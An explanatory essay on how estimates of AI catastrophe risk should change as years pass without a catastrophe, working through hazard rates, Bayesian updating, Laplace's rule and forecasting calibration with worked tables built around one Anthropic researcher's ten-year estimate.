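# Should estimates of AI risk change with new evidence only, or also as time passes?

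## What a risk estimate says about time

A risk estimate for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a probability that AI will cause some serious harm, such as the death of everyone or the permanent loss of human control over the technology. AI researchers, company executives and forecasters have published many of these estimates, often for a stated period (within ten years, by 2030, before 2100). People may want to revise their estimates as that period passes. Evidence-driven updating means changing an estimate only after learning something about AI or the world. Time-driven updating means changing it because time has passed, with no other news. People who interpret the evidence about AI in the same way can still disagree about whether the passage of time alone is a reason to change an estimate.

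Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned with a public warning, Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic itself has not adopted the figure, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out.

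Now suppose it is September 2031, humanity is still here, and Hubinger has learned nothing else that bears on the matter. In a field that moves this fast the supposition is absurd, but it isolates the effect of time. What should the number be? (Hubinger gave 10% as a floor. The arithmetic below treats it as exactly 10%.)

### Four kinds of estimate

That depends on whether the ten years end on a fixed date. If Hubinger meant "by September 2036", he gave a fixed-deadline estimate, the probability that an event happens by a named date. His 10% then means that the catastrophe happens in ten of a hundred possible futures. If it comes before September 2031 in five of them and afterwards in the other five, reaching that date without a catastrophe rules out the first five. That leaves five catastrophes in 95 futures, so the estimate falls to about 5%. If only two of the ten came before September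 2031, the estimate would fall only to eight in 98, or about 8%.

Hubinger may instead have meant that, with AI in its present state, any ten-year period carries a 10% risk. That is a rolling-window estimate, the probability that the event happens within a set number of years from when the estimate is given. If he posted the same sentence again in 2031, it would be a new claim about the years to 2041, and the estimate would still be 10% unless the danger had changed.

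Engineers who manage dangerous technology tend to express risk as a rate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites two official limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set limits by the capability levels that trigger safeguards, so the field has few official rates to compare. But a 10% risk per decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the British regulator's limit for one plant. If the danger is steady, this yearly estimate will still be 1% in 2031.

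Other estimates have no time period. "This model would sabotage its overseers" is a claim about how one AI system is disposed to act, and whether it is true does not change with time after training ends. Hubinger made a related claim when he wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as quoted by Manx Radio. Someone judging in 2031 whether the models of 2026 were dangerous could learn from what people had seen those models do since 2026 and from any new tests of them, but not from the date itself. The phrase "present models", however, would refer to different systems in 2031.

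News coverage sometimes mixes these kinds of estimates. Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, had written that extinction or something similarly bad could come "in the next few years". Neither gave a probability in the posts that Axios quoted. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, then combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. If the risk is even across the ten years that Hubinger's estimate covers, his 10% implies about 4.4% by the end of 2030, whereas 10% by that date would imply about 22% over the full ten years.

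Reporting on a survey of experts made the same mistake in a less obvious way. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks from 2025 to 2030. For 18 of the risks, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, defined as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or intangible damage on a similar scale. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a probability "over the next five years". Five years from that month ends in 2031, and more than a year of the survey's period had already passed.

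Some well-known risk estimates reach the public without a time period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of extinction as 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's as up to 20%, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's chance of things going "really, really badly" as 25%. Nobody can work out from those numbers alone what the estimates should be in 2031.

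### Probability, Bayes' rule and hazard rates

These percentages are degrees of belief, or credences, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly a person believes something. They are not frequencies in the ordinary sense, because nobody can run the next decade a hundred times and count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard rule for changing credences, which philosophers call conditionalization. When a person learns a fact, they set their credence in every possibility it excludes to zero, then scale up the rest in proportion until they sum to one. The count of futures above followed this rule, with "no catastrophe before September 2031" as the fact.

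Evidence often excludes neither of two hypotheses and merely fits one better. For that case there is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule runs:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

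The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes as how much better a hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does.

Scott Alexander gives an example in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a late 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten. On one theory, each new type of weapon that America sends to Ukraine carries a 2% chance that Vladimir Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon. On a second theory, the chance is zero. Suppose someone considers the two theories equally likely, and then America sends three new types of weapon without a launch. The first theory gave that outcome a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.94, and the second gave it 1. The outcome is therefore only weak evidence of safety, lowering the person's credence in the first theory from 50% to about 48.5%.

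Describing risks that run over time requires two more terms from the statistics of lifetimes. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute, defines the survival function as the probability that a unit lasts beyond a given time. In the AI case, the survival probability for 2036 is the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by then. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next.

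A steady risk of 1.05% a year amounts to a risk of about 10% per decade. The chance of getting through one year is 0.9895, so the chance of getting through ten in a row is 0.9895 to the tenth power, or about 0.90.

Hazard rates can change over time, as human mortality does with age. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 0.9% of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, but the figure was 8.2% among those aged 75 or over. Having lived a long time is therefore no reason to expect a lower risk of death next year.

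The arithmetic is easier to follow with a machine part, such as the car fuel pump in an example from NIST. The pumps run 800 hours a year, and about 30% fail within five years. Because they wear, their hazard rate rises with use. The table extends the example to year ten and adds a hypothetical pump that has the same five-year failure rate but does not wear.

| | Wearing pump, new | Wearing pump, after five years without failure | Steady pump, new | Steady pump, after five years without failure |
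|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails before it is ten years old (fixed deadline) | 63% | 48% | 51% | 30% |
| Fails in the next five years (rolling window) | 30% | 48% | 30% | 30% |
| Hazard rate now, per year | 0% | 11% | 7% | 7% |

For the pump that wears out, the same five years without a failure move the two estimates in opposite directions. The fixed-deadline estimate falls from 63% to 48% because half the period has passed, while the rolling-window estimate rises from 30% to 48% because the pump is older. The only new evidence in either case is that the pump still works.

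Risk may also depend on something other than calendar time. NIST measures the pump's life in hours of use, so a pump on a warehouse shelf does not age. Some models of AI risk start counting time at an event. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard that builds up during a takeoff, a stretch of very fast AI progress. Its baseline scenario uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The paper uses these as illustrative inputs, not as estimates of the real risk. At a constant hazard, 75% over 18 months is a little over 7% a month. If the danger has this shape, years that pass before the takeoff do not reduce the 75%. Someone who lowers a ten-year estimate in equal steps from 2026 is assuming that the hazard has already begun.

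### Two positions on elapsed time

Alexander's essay also makes the case for leaving an estimate alone. He imagines a pundit, Penny Panic, who warns before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. He argues that readers should start with some fixed chance of dictatorship per term, and that "you shouldn't change that number unless you get some new evidence."

The statistician Jonas Moss had taken what looks like the opposite view in August 2022: "Probabilistic forecasts can rationally be updated without anything happening except the passage of time."

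Much of the conflict between Alexander and Moss arises because they are discussing different kinds of estimate. Alexander's fixed number is a hazard rate, the chance of the event in each term. Moss has in mind questions of the form "will this happen by such a date?" If the chance per term is fixed, the forecast for such a question should fall with each safe term, because fewer terms remain in which the event could occur. Forecasters routinely make this adjustment. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, describes them "notching their forecasts down periodically" on questions about a head of state's death or the outbreak of a war. But when the outcome falls on a set day, as with an election result, Moss expects no drift in the forecast while people wait.

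Moss and Alexander also agree more about what counts as evidence than the two quotations suggest. Moss defends time-driven updating on the grounds that the passage of time is often itself evidence, because the event could have happened and did not. Alexander treats a term without a dictatorship the same way in his arithmetic. Suppose a reader puts the chance of dictatorship at 0.00001% per term, Penny puts it at 90%, and the reader thinks the two of them equally likely to be right. The reader's blended estimate is 45%. After three safe terms, Alexander calculates in Astral Codex Ten, it should be 0.09%, because three safe terms had only a one in a thousand chance if Penny was right. The only new information from those years is that no dictatorship occurred. Whether to call that "new evidence" or "the passage of time" is partly a choice of words, and Bayes' rule gives the same estimate either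 way.

Alexander limits his rule to risks whose underlying hazard stays constant over time. Other hazards grow, as when an old ruler's chance of dying rises with age or a drug becomes more likely to poison as the dose increases. He puts AI among the growing hazards because it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous at any level of technology, and he recommends starting from a rising curve instead of a fixed number. So his rule doesn't support holding Hubinger's 10% constant until news arrives. On Alexander's view of AI, the decade starting in 2031 could deserve a higher estimate than the decade starting in 2026, even if the years between pass without an accident.

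## How an estimate with a fixed deadline changes while nothing happens

One formula covers both Alexander's growing hazards and Moss's falling forecasts. It gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, given that part of the period has already passed without it.

### Deriving the formula

Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) the survival probability. Over a short interval of length dt, the event happens in a share h(t) × dt of the futures that have avoided it so far, so S(t) falls by S(t) × h(t) × dt. The hazard rate is therefore the proportional rate at which the survival probability falls. In calculus, that is the downward slope of its natural logarithm:

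h(t) = −(d/dt) log S(t)

Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of lecture notes from Princeton, then integrates both sides from the start, when S = 1, to time t:

S(t) = exp(−∫h(u)du from 0 to t)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The integral adds up the hazard over the whole interval to give the cumulative hazard, which Rodríguez suggests thinking of as "the sum of the risks you face".

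The last step is the conditionalization rule from the count of a hundred futures. Of the futures that reach time t without the event, a share S(H) ÷ S(t) also reach the deadline H without it. Dividing one exponential by another subtracts their exponents, so the hazard before t cancels out:

P(event by H, given none by t) = 1 − exp(−∫h(u)du from t to H)

The estimate depends only on the hazard between now and the deadline. As t approaches H, that interval shrinks, and because a hazard rate is never negative, the integral cannot grow, so the estimate can only fall or stay level. It stays level through any years that carry no hazard, such as the years before takeoff in a model where the danger starts with takeoff, and it reaches zero at the deadline.

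This assumes that the forecaster already knows the hazard rates. A forecaster who is unsure of them will also learn about them from years without the event, and will usually lower the estimate faster. The formula also applies to events that may never happen, such as an AI catastrophe. Rodríguez gives the example of marriage, where the hazard rate is well defined even though some people stay single for life.

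### Ten percent within ten years

Suppose the chance of catastrophe within ten years was initially 10%, and five years have passed without one. The initial probability of surviving all ten years was 0.9, so the cumulative hazard was −log 0.9, or 0.1054. That total doesn't determine how the hazard is spread over the ten years. The table compares a constant hazard with one that grows as the square of time, so that it is four times as high in year ten as in year five.

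| Step | Constant hazard | Hazard growing as the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate u years after the start | 0.01054 | 0.000316 × u² |
| Cumulative hazard, years 0 to 10 | 0.1054 | 0.1054 |
| **Chance of catastrophe in ten years, seen at the start** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Cumulative hazard, years 0 to 5 | 0.0527 | 0.0132 |
| Chance of catastrophe in the first five years, seen at the start | 5.1% | 1.3% |
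| Cumulative hazard, years 5 to 10 | 0.0527 | 0.0922 |
| **Chance by the original deadline, seen after five quiet years** | **5.1%** | **8.8%** |
| Cumulative hazard, years 5 to 15 | 0.1054 | 0.3424 |
| **Chance in the next ten years, seen after five quiet years** | **10%** | **29%** |

With the growing hazard, the first five years carry so little of the risk that getting through them barely lowers the fixed-deadline estimate. Most of the fall comes near the deadline. After eight quiet years the estimate is still 5.0%, while the constant-hazard estimate is down to 2.1%. The estimate for the next ten years, however, nearly triples after five quiet years, because that window includes years ten to fifteen, which are far more dangerous than any in the original period.

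Someone in 2031 who could measure only the current hazard rate would wrongly conclude that the world with the growing hazard is the safer one. At year five, that hazard is only 0.8% a year, lower than the constant 1.05% in the other world, and it does not exceed the constant rate until well into the sixth year.

### Moss's prediction curves

Moss turned this formula into a forecasting tool, the conditional prediction curve. The curve shows the forecast a person would give at time t if they had missed all the news since an earlier time s and knew only that the event had not happened yet. Someone who revises Hubinger's 10% in 2031 having learned nothing else is in this position. Moss argues that forecasters should submit a whole curve instead of a single number, so that they don't have to return to a question every week just to lower their forecast. They would draw a new curve only when news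 arrived.

Moss works with q, the probability that the event does not happen by the deadline. If the hazard is constant, the curve needs no information beyond the original forecast:

q(t) = q(s)^((H − t) ÷ (H − s))

In the running example, half the period remains, so q is 0.9 to the power 0.5, or 0.949, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.1%. When q starts high, as it does here, the chance of catastrophe falls at an almost constant rate as time passes.

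The second form in Moss's post uses the Weibull hazard, a standard model in reliability engineering, in which the cumulative hazard grows as time to the power k:

q(t) = q(s)^((H^k − t^k) ÷ (H^k − s^k))

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The growing hazard in the table is the case k = 3, where the exponent is 875 ÷ 1,000 and 0.9 to the power 0.875 is 0.912.

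Moss's example of a rising hazard is whether India would have at least 200 nuclear warheads by the end of 2023. A 2021 estimate had put the number at 160. India would have to build 40 more, so it was much more likely to reach 200 late in the period than early. Suppose someone gave this a 5% chance a year before the deadline. Six months later, with no news, the forecast should be 4.4% if k is 3, but 2.5% if k is 1.

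The third form, the Gompertz–Makeham hazard, comes from the study of human mortality. It adds a constant background risk, λ, to a risk that grows exponentially with age, αe^(βt). The cumulative hazard from t to the deadline is then:

(α ÷ β) × (e^(βH) − e^(βt)) + λ × (H − t)

For AI, the background term might represent dangers that today's systems already pose, and the exponential term might represent dangers that grow with capability. The next table applies four hazard functions to the same 10% estimate. In the Gompertz–Makeham row, each term contributes half of the cumulative hazard over the original ten years, and the exponential term doubles every two years.

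| Hazard | By the original deadline, after five quiet years | In the next ten years, after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (Weibull, k = ½) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Constant (Weibull, k = 1) | 5.1% | 10% |
| Background plus exponential growth (Gompertz–Makeham) | 6.9% | 30% |
| Growing as the square of time (Weibull, k = 3) | 8.8% | 29% |

In 2026, all four forecasters would have said "10% within ten years." By 2031, their estimates for the original deadline differ by a factor of almost three, and their estimates for the next ten years differ by a factor of more than five, even though they have not disagreed about any news.

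Forecasting the risk for a second date at the start would have exposed much of the disagreement. Moss points out that two forecasts are enough to solve for k. If someone puts the risk at 10% within ten years and 2% within five, k is about 2.4, and the estimate after five quiet years should be 8.2%. Most published AI risk estimates give at most one date, so readers have to guess k.

The shape of the hazard sometimes makes little difference. Moss used the Gompertz–Makeham form to estimate the chance that Vladimir Putin would stay in power until August 2030, combining a risk of death that rises with age, a constant background risk, and a risk of a coup over the war in Ukraine that fades with time. The resulting curve was almost identical to the one for a constant hazard. Moss suspected that the rising and fading risks had cancelled out, but did not know whether the same would happen in other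 cases. There is no reason to expect this in the AI example unless some large danger is fading while the others grow.

*Decay Functions*, a post about building an AI forecasting bot, describes using a language model to sort questions by how their hazard is likely to change over time. A ceasefire is most likely to collapse in its first days or weeks, so its hazard falls. Negotiators over the American debt ceiling tend to hold out until the last moment, so the hazard of a deal rises steeply. The post puts 10% of the probability of a deal in the first eleven months, 35% in the final two weeks before the last day, and 55% on the last day.

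In the post's outline, the bot takes the original estimate, subtracts the probability assigned to the time that has already passed, and reports the remainder. The result is too low because the bot doesn't divide by S(t). Suppose the chance of a deal was 70% at the start, and 31.5 points of that were assigned to the days before the last one. On the morning of the last day, the bot would report 38.5%. But an early deal has been ruled out, so S(t) is 68.5% and the correct estimate is 38.5 ÷ 68.5, or 56%. The error is small when the risk is small. In the constant-hazard example, the bot would report 5.0% instead of 5.1%.

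### "By a date" and "on a date"

Only "by a date" questions drift. When the outcome falls on a set day, as when Ontario voted in June 2022, Moss's curve is flat, because nobody could have won that election in April and a quiet April therefore excluded no possible outcome. (For questions about which of two events will come first, the curve can take any shape.)

The wording of a question does not always show which sort it is. In early 2022 forecasters were estimating the probability that Volodymyr Zelenskyy would still be president of Ukraine on 22 April. The question named a single day, but he could have lost office on any day before it, and *Ukraine 4 Prediction Market Movement Modeling*, a commentary on the forecasts, called the market "a clear example of a time progression". "Will humans still control AI on 1 January 2036?" works the same way if a loss of control would be permanent. Whether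 a summit scheduled for that day will adopt a treaty is a true "on a date" question, so its forecast should change only with news.

The difference also affects how people judge forecasts before the deadline. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, gives the example of the thirty-year earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published for California in 2008. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. If people looked only at the earthquakes so far, the survey would seem to have underestimated the danger, because forecasts for areas where nothing has happened cannot be counted as correct until 2038.

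If a thousand separate risks each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster within ten years, with a constant hazard, about 51 will have caused one after five years and the other 949 will be unsettled. Anyone who scores only the settled cases will find that events with a forecast of 10% happened every time. Lehmann found a milder version of this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 of 2,018 settled questions had deadlines still to come, but including them raised the measured frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts.

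The simple fix is to leave out every question whose deadline has not arrived. Lehmann prefers that forecasters state a probability for each year, because the forecasts for past years could then be checked. The survey could have asked for these yearly probabilities, which would also have shown how the risk changes from year to year, as "10% within ten years" does not.

### Why a predictable fall is not a mistake

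A forecast that people can expect to fall looks irrational. If a forecaster expects to say 5% in 2031, why not say 5% now?

In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), Alexander puzzled over the steady decline of a Metaculus forecast. The estimated chance that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April had dropped from 69% to 14% in two weeks, declining almost every day. If a stock fell that steadily, he wrote, investors should notice and bet on a further fall, which would end the pattern. He wondered whether forecasters were updating too slowly or were too easily swayed by Ukrainian propaganda.

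The principle behind his suspicion is conservation of expected evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states it as a rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities that one might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by its chance. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation. The proof is short. Let C be a catastrophe by the deadline and Q a quiet first five years. Every future with a catastrophe either had a quiet first five years or did not, so:

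P(C) = P(C and Q) + P(C and not Q)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as:

P(C) = P(C given Q) × P(Q) + P(C given not Q) × P(not Q)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later estimates. In the constant-hazard example, there is a 94.9% chance of five quiet years, after which the estimate is 5.1%, and a 5.1% chance that the catastrophe has happened, which makes the estimate 100%. The first possibility contributes 4.9 points to the average and the second 5.1, for a total of 10%. (If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be there to write down 100%, but that future still counts in today's average.)

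So the rule applies to the average change and allows a fall to be much more likely than a rise. LessWrong's entry on the rule is unclear on this point. It advises readers who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to "just go ahead and update now". A forecaster who took this literally would say 5.1% in 2026, ignoring possible catastrophes in the first five years. The advice is right only if "direction" means the direction of the average change. Lewis warns that forecasters who try to account for the decline early, by jumping towards 0 or 1, become overconfident and no more accurate.

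The balance holds at every moment as well as over five years. If p is the current estimate, the formula implies that, while nothing happens, p falls at a rate of h × (1 − p). The event occurs at rate h and would raise the estimate by 1 − p, to 1. The expected rise and the expected fall are therefore equal, however the hazard varies over time. At the start of the constant-hazard example, the estimate falls by about 0.95 points a year, which matches a 1.05% yearly chance of a 90-point rise.

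A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post responding to Alexander's puzzle, illustrated the pattern with a ten-sided die rolled once a day for ten days. The question is whether a 0 will come up. The chance of ten rolls without a 0 is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the forecast starts at 65%. If no 0 appears, the forecast falls by a larger amount each day, reaching 61% after one roll, 41% after five, 10% after nine and zero after ten. Yet no bettor could expect to profit by selling on the first day. The first roll has a 90% chance of lowering the forecast by 3.9 points and a 10% chance of raising it by 34.9, so the expected change is zero.

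If the risk of catastrophe is a steady 10% per decade, the chance of one within a hundred years is 65% at the start. After five decades without one, the chance for the rest of the period falls to 41%, even though the risk for the next decade is still 10%.

The comparison with stocks supports the forecasters. Another comment on the post gives the example of a company that offers $200 a share for a second company that has been trading at $100. The price might jump to $170, then rise slowly towards $200 as the closing date approaches, because less time remains for the deal to collapse. If the deal does collapse, the price drops back to about $100.

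Alexander added a reader's similar answer to his own post. A forecast of whether a single radioactive atom of iodine-131 will decay by 1 April would fall steadily unless the atom decayed, when it would jump to 100%. A steady decline is therefore compatible with good forecasting, but the passage of time explains only part of the fall in the Kyiv forecast. With a constant daily risk and a deadline of 1 April, the forecast should have fallen from 69% on 28 February to about 48% by 14 March, but Metaculus showed 14%. *Ukraine 4 Prediction Market Movement Modeling* partly explains the difference. Each day that Kyiv held out made it more likely to hold out the next day, and Russia seemed to have shifted its effort towards the Donbas.

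The same balance appears when the forecast is a date instead of a probability. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as a series of randomly timed ideas, each of which makes the next arrive sooner on average, until progress becomes infinitely fast and the model breaks down. In one version, every idea doubles the AI's capability, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and the breakdown is expected in 19 months. If a month passes without an idea, the breakdown is still expected in 19 months, so its expected date has moved a month later. The first idea moves that date 4.5 months earlier. Since the average wait for that idea is also 4.5 months, the delays and the advance cancel out on average. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI development.

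None of this limits how rolling-window estimates may change. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, separate fixed-event sequences, in which every forecast concerns the same outcome, from rolling-event sequences, in which each forecast has its own outcome. A fixed-event sequence is calibrated if each forecast matches the true chances given all the forecasts so far. They prove that this holds exactly when the sequence, with the outcome itself as its last entry, is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the present one. The estimates of 10% for 2026 to 2036 and 29% for 2031 to 2041 concern different events, so the martingale condition doesn't restrict the rise from one to the other, even if the forecaster expected it from the start.

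### The clock and the quiet

Suppose a player in the die game leaves the room at the start and comes back after five rolls, without hearing the results. Half the time has gone, but the player's estimate should still be 65%. If the player then learns that no 0 has come up, the estimate should fall to 41%. The same amount of time has passed in both cases, so the estimate changes because of the news that the event has not happened.

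When an estimate is about whether something will happen by a fixed date, updating on evidence and updating on the passage of time amount to the same thing. Someone who changes such an estimate only in response to evidence must still lower it as years pass without the event, unless those years carried no risk. Time and evidence are especially hard to separate in the case of human extinction, because anyone who can read the date also knows that extinction has not happened.

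People might not immediately notice a permanent loss of control over AI. Suppose the hazard is constant, the ten-year risk was 10% at the start, and a loss of control in the first five years would have had a 50% chance of being noticed by year five. Five years without any sign of one would then lower the estimate for the original ten-year period to 7.6%, rather than the 5.1% it would reach if any loss of control were certain to have been noticed.

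## What years without a catastrophe show about the yearly risk

The formula for fixed deadlines needs a known hazard rate, and nobody knows the hazard rate of an AI catastrophe. A forecaster can instead assign a credence to each of many possible rates, then shift credence toward the lower rates as years pass without a catastrophe. The estimate for the next decade may then fall even though the danger has not changed.

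### Learning a rate from zero events

In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely a long unbroken run is to end at the next opportunity. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes his model as an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball n times, putting it back each time, and every ball is white. Laplace assumed that all mixtures were equally likely at the start and applied Bayes' rule to each draw. The chance that the next ball is black is then 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is 50% before the first draw, 14% after five draws and about 1% after a hundred.

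Each white ball drawn is evidence that the urn holds fewer black balls, even though the mixture stays the same. As Ord writes, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." An urn that is half black gives five white balls in a row only about 3% of the time, while an urn that is 1% black does so about 95% of the time.

Trials are harder to count with years than with balls, because a year is an arbitrary unit. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose records cover a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. They disagree because they started from different assumptions. Before seeing any records, the first would have given a decade without an earthquake a 50% chance,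 and the second 9%.

As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 50%, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. After T years without an event, the chance of one in the next τ years is τ ÷ (T + τ). For AI, the result depends heavily on when the count begins. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gives four years without a catastrophe and a 71% chance of one in the next ten. Counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, gives a 12.5% chance. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule works badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

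A forecaster can build such reasons in with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians use for unknown rates. It gives each possible hazard rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and the average rate is a ÷ b. If the true rate is λ, the chance of t quiet years is e^(−λt). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the product is the same curve with b + t in place of b. Averaging the chance of τ more quiet years over the new curve then gives:

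P(event in the next τ years, given t quiet years) = 1 − ((b + t) ÷ (b + t + τ))^a

The number b acts like a run of years without a catastrophe that the forecaster had in mind before the count began. The number a measures how closely the forecaster's beliefs cluster around the average rate. Sevilla and Erdil's rule sets a to 1 and b to 0, which means it assumes no earlier record.

### Two forecasters after five quiet years

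Suppose two forecasters both use a = 1. The first begins with a 10% risk per decade, which requires b = 90, and the second begins with 50%, which requires b = 10. The table shows their estimates after five years without a catastrophe.

| | Began at 10% per decade | Began at 50% per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Next ten years, seen at the start | 10% | 50% |
| **Next ten years, after five quiet years** | **9.5%** | **40%** |
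| By the original deadline, after five quiet years | 5.0% | 25% |
| By the original deadline, had the rate been known and constant | 5.1% | 29% |
| Quiet years needed to halve the average yearly rate | 90 | 10 |

The same five years lowered the second forecaster's estimate by ten percentage points and the first's by only half a point. Quiet years lower high estimates more than low ones because a low estimate already implied that the years would probably be quiet. The second forecaster would need 80 quiet years to reach 10%, where the first started.

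A catastrophe that people survived would have a much larger effect. If one had occurred during the five years, the first forecaster's a would rise to 2, and the estimate for the next decade would be 18%.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, found the same pattern in estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. Davidson treated each year of research since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 100, 100 failures halve it, and another 200 halve it again. From a starting chance of 1 in 300, the 64 failures up to 2020 left a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concluded that anyone whose estimate was much below 5% must have thought AGI very difficult from the outset, because the failures alone could not justify an estimate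 that low.

The beliefs behind a 10% estimate also affect how far it should fall. All four forecasters in the next table start at 10% per decade.

| Belief at the start | Next ten years, after five quiet years |
|---|---|
| The risk is certainly 10% per decade | 10% |
| The rate is uncertain (gamma, a = 1, b = 90) | 9.5% |
| 20% credence in a risk of 50% per decade, otherwise no risk | 7.5% |
| 10.1% credence in a risk of 99% per decade, otherwise no risk | 1.1% |

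The last forecaster thinks that AI is probably harmless but that, if it is not, disaster will come soon. Five years without a catastrophe nearly rule out the dangerous case, so the forecaster's estimate falls sharply. Someone who publishes a 10% estimate should therefore also say whether they mean a moderate danger or a small chance of an extreme one.

Alexander's example of new weapons for Ukraine, in Astral Codex Ten, has the same structure but a much smaller danger. The riskier theory puts the risk at 2% per step. Three safe steps lower the credence in that theory only from 50% to 48.5%, so the risk of the next step falls from 1% to 0.97%. It would take 55 safe steps to bring the credence below 25%. If that theory had put the risk at 50% per step, three safe steps would have lowered the credence to 11%.

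Alexander concludes that people should lose trust slowly in someone who warns of a small risk and quickly in someone who warns of a large one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95% if the risk is a steady 10% per decade, and 32% if it is 90%. If no catastrophe has happened by 2031, that would be some evidence against a forecaster who had said 90%, but almost none against Hubinger.

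### Past years involved weaker systems

All of this assumes that the years without a catastrophe were representative of the years to come. The LessWrong discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* includes the objection that technology improves over time, so the chance of success in AI development should rise from one trial to the next. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because the AI of 1990 could not have killed everyone, so its not doing so is no evidence about the AI of 2031.

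One response is to start the count later. Davidson calls the first year counted the regime start-time and compares 1956 with 2000. With a starting chance of 1 in 100 per year, moving the start to 2000 raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%, because it leaves out 44 years without AGI.

Another approach is to measure the record in units other than years. Davidson also treated percentage increases in total researcher-years, or in the computing power used for the largest systems, as trials. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain far more trials than the same number of earlier years. The central estimate of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power, though the last estimate also gives half its weight to a later start. Applied to catastrophes, this method would give more weight to a catastrophe-free year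 with many powerful systems in use than to one with a few weak systems.

The mathematics of learning can also be applied to a growing hazard. Ord supposes that the hazard grows as a known power of time, but that its overall scale is unknown and might be arbitrarily close to zero. Continued survival is evidence that the scale is small, and this eventually outweighs the growth, so the estimated hazard falls even though the true hazard is rising.

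The estimates may take a long time to fall, however. Suppose the two forecasters believe that the hazard grows as the square of time, as in an earlier example, and are unsure only of its scale. After five quiet years, the first forecaster's estimate for the next decade rises from 10% to 26%, and the second's from 50% to 74%. If they had been certain of the scale, the estimates would have risen to 29% and 90%. The quiet years therefore lowered their estimates of the scale, but not enough to offset the hazard's growth. The first forecaster's estimate of the current hazard would keep rising for 26 years, and the second's for almost 13.

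Ord shows that this eventual fall does not happen if the hazard grows exponentially. If the hazard doubled every two years, both forecasters' estimates of the current rate would climb towards 0.35 per year and stay there, however many years passed without a catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the danger from AI grows like this, but it is a serious possibility, because the computing power behind the largest systems has grown exponentially for decades. If the danger begins only once AI reaches some unknown level of ability, a smooth curve is the wrong model.

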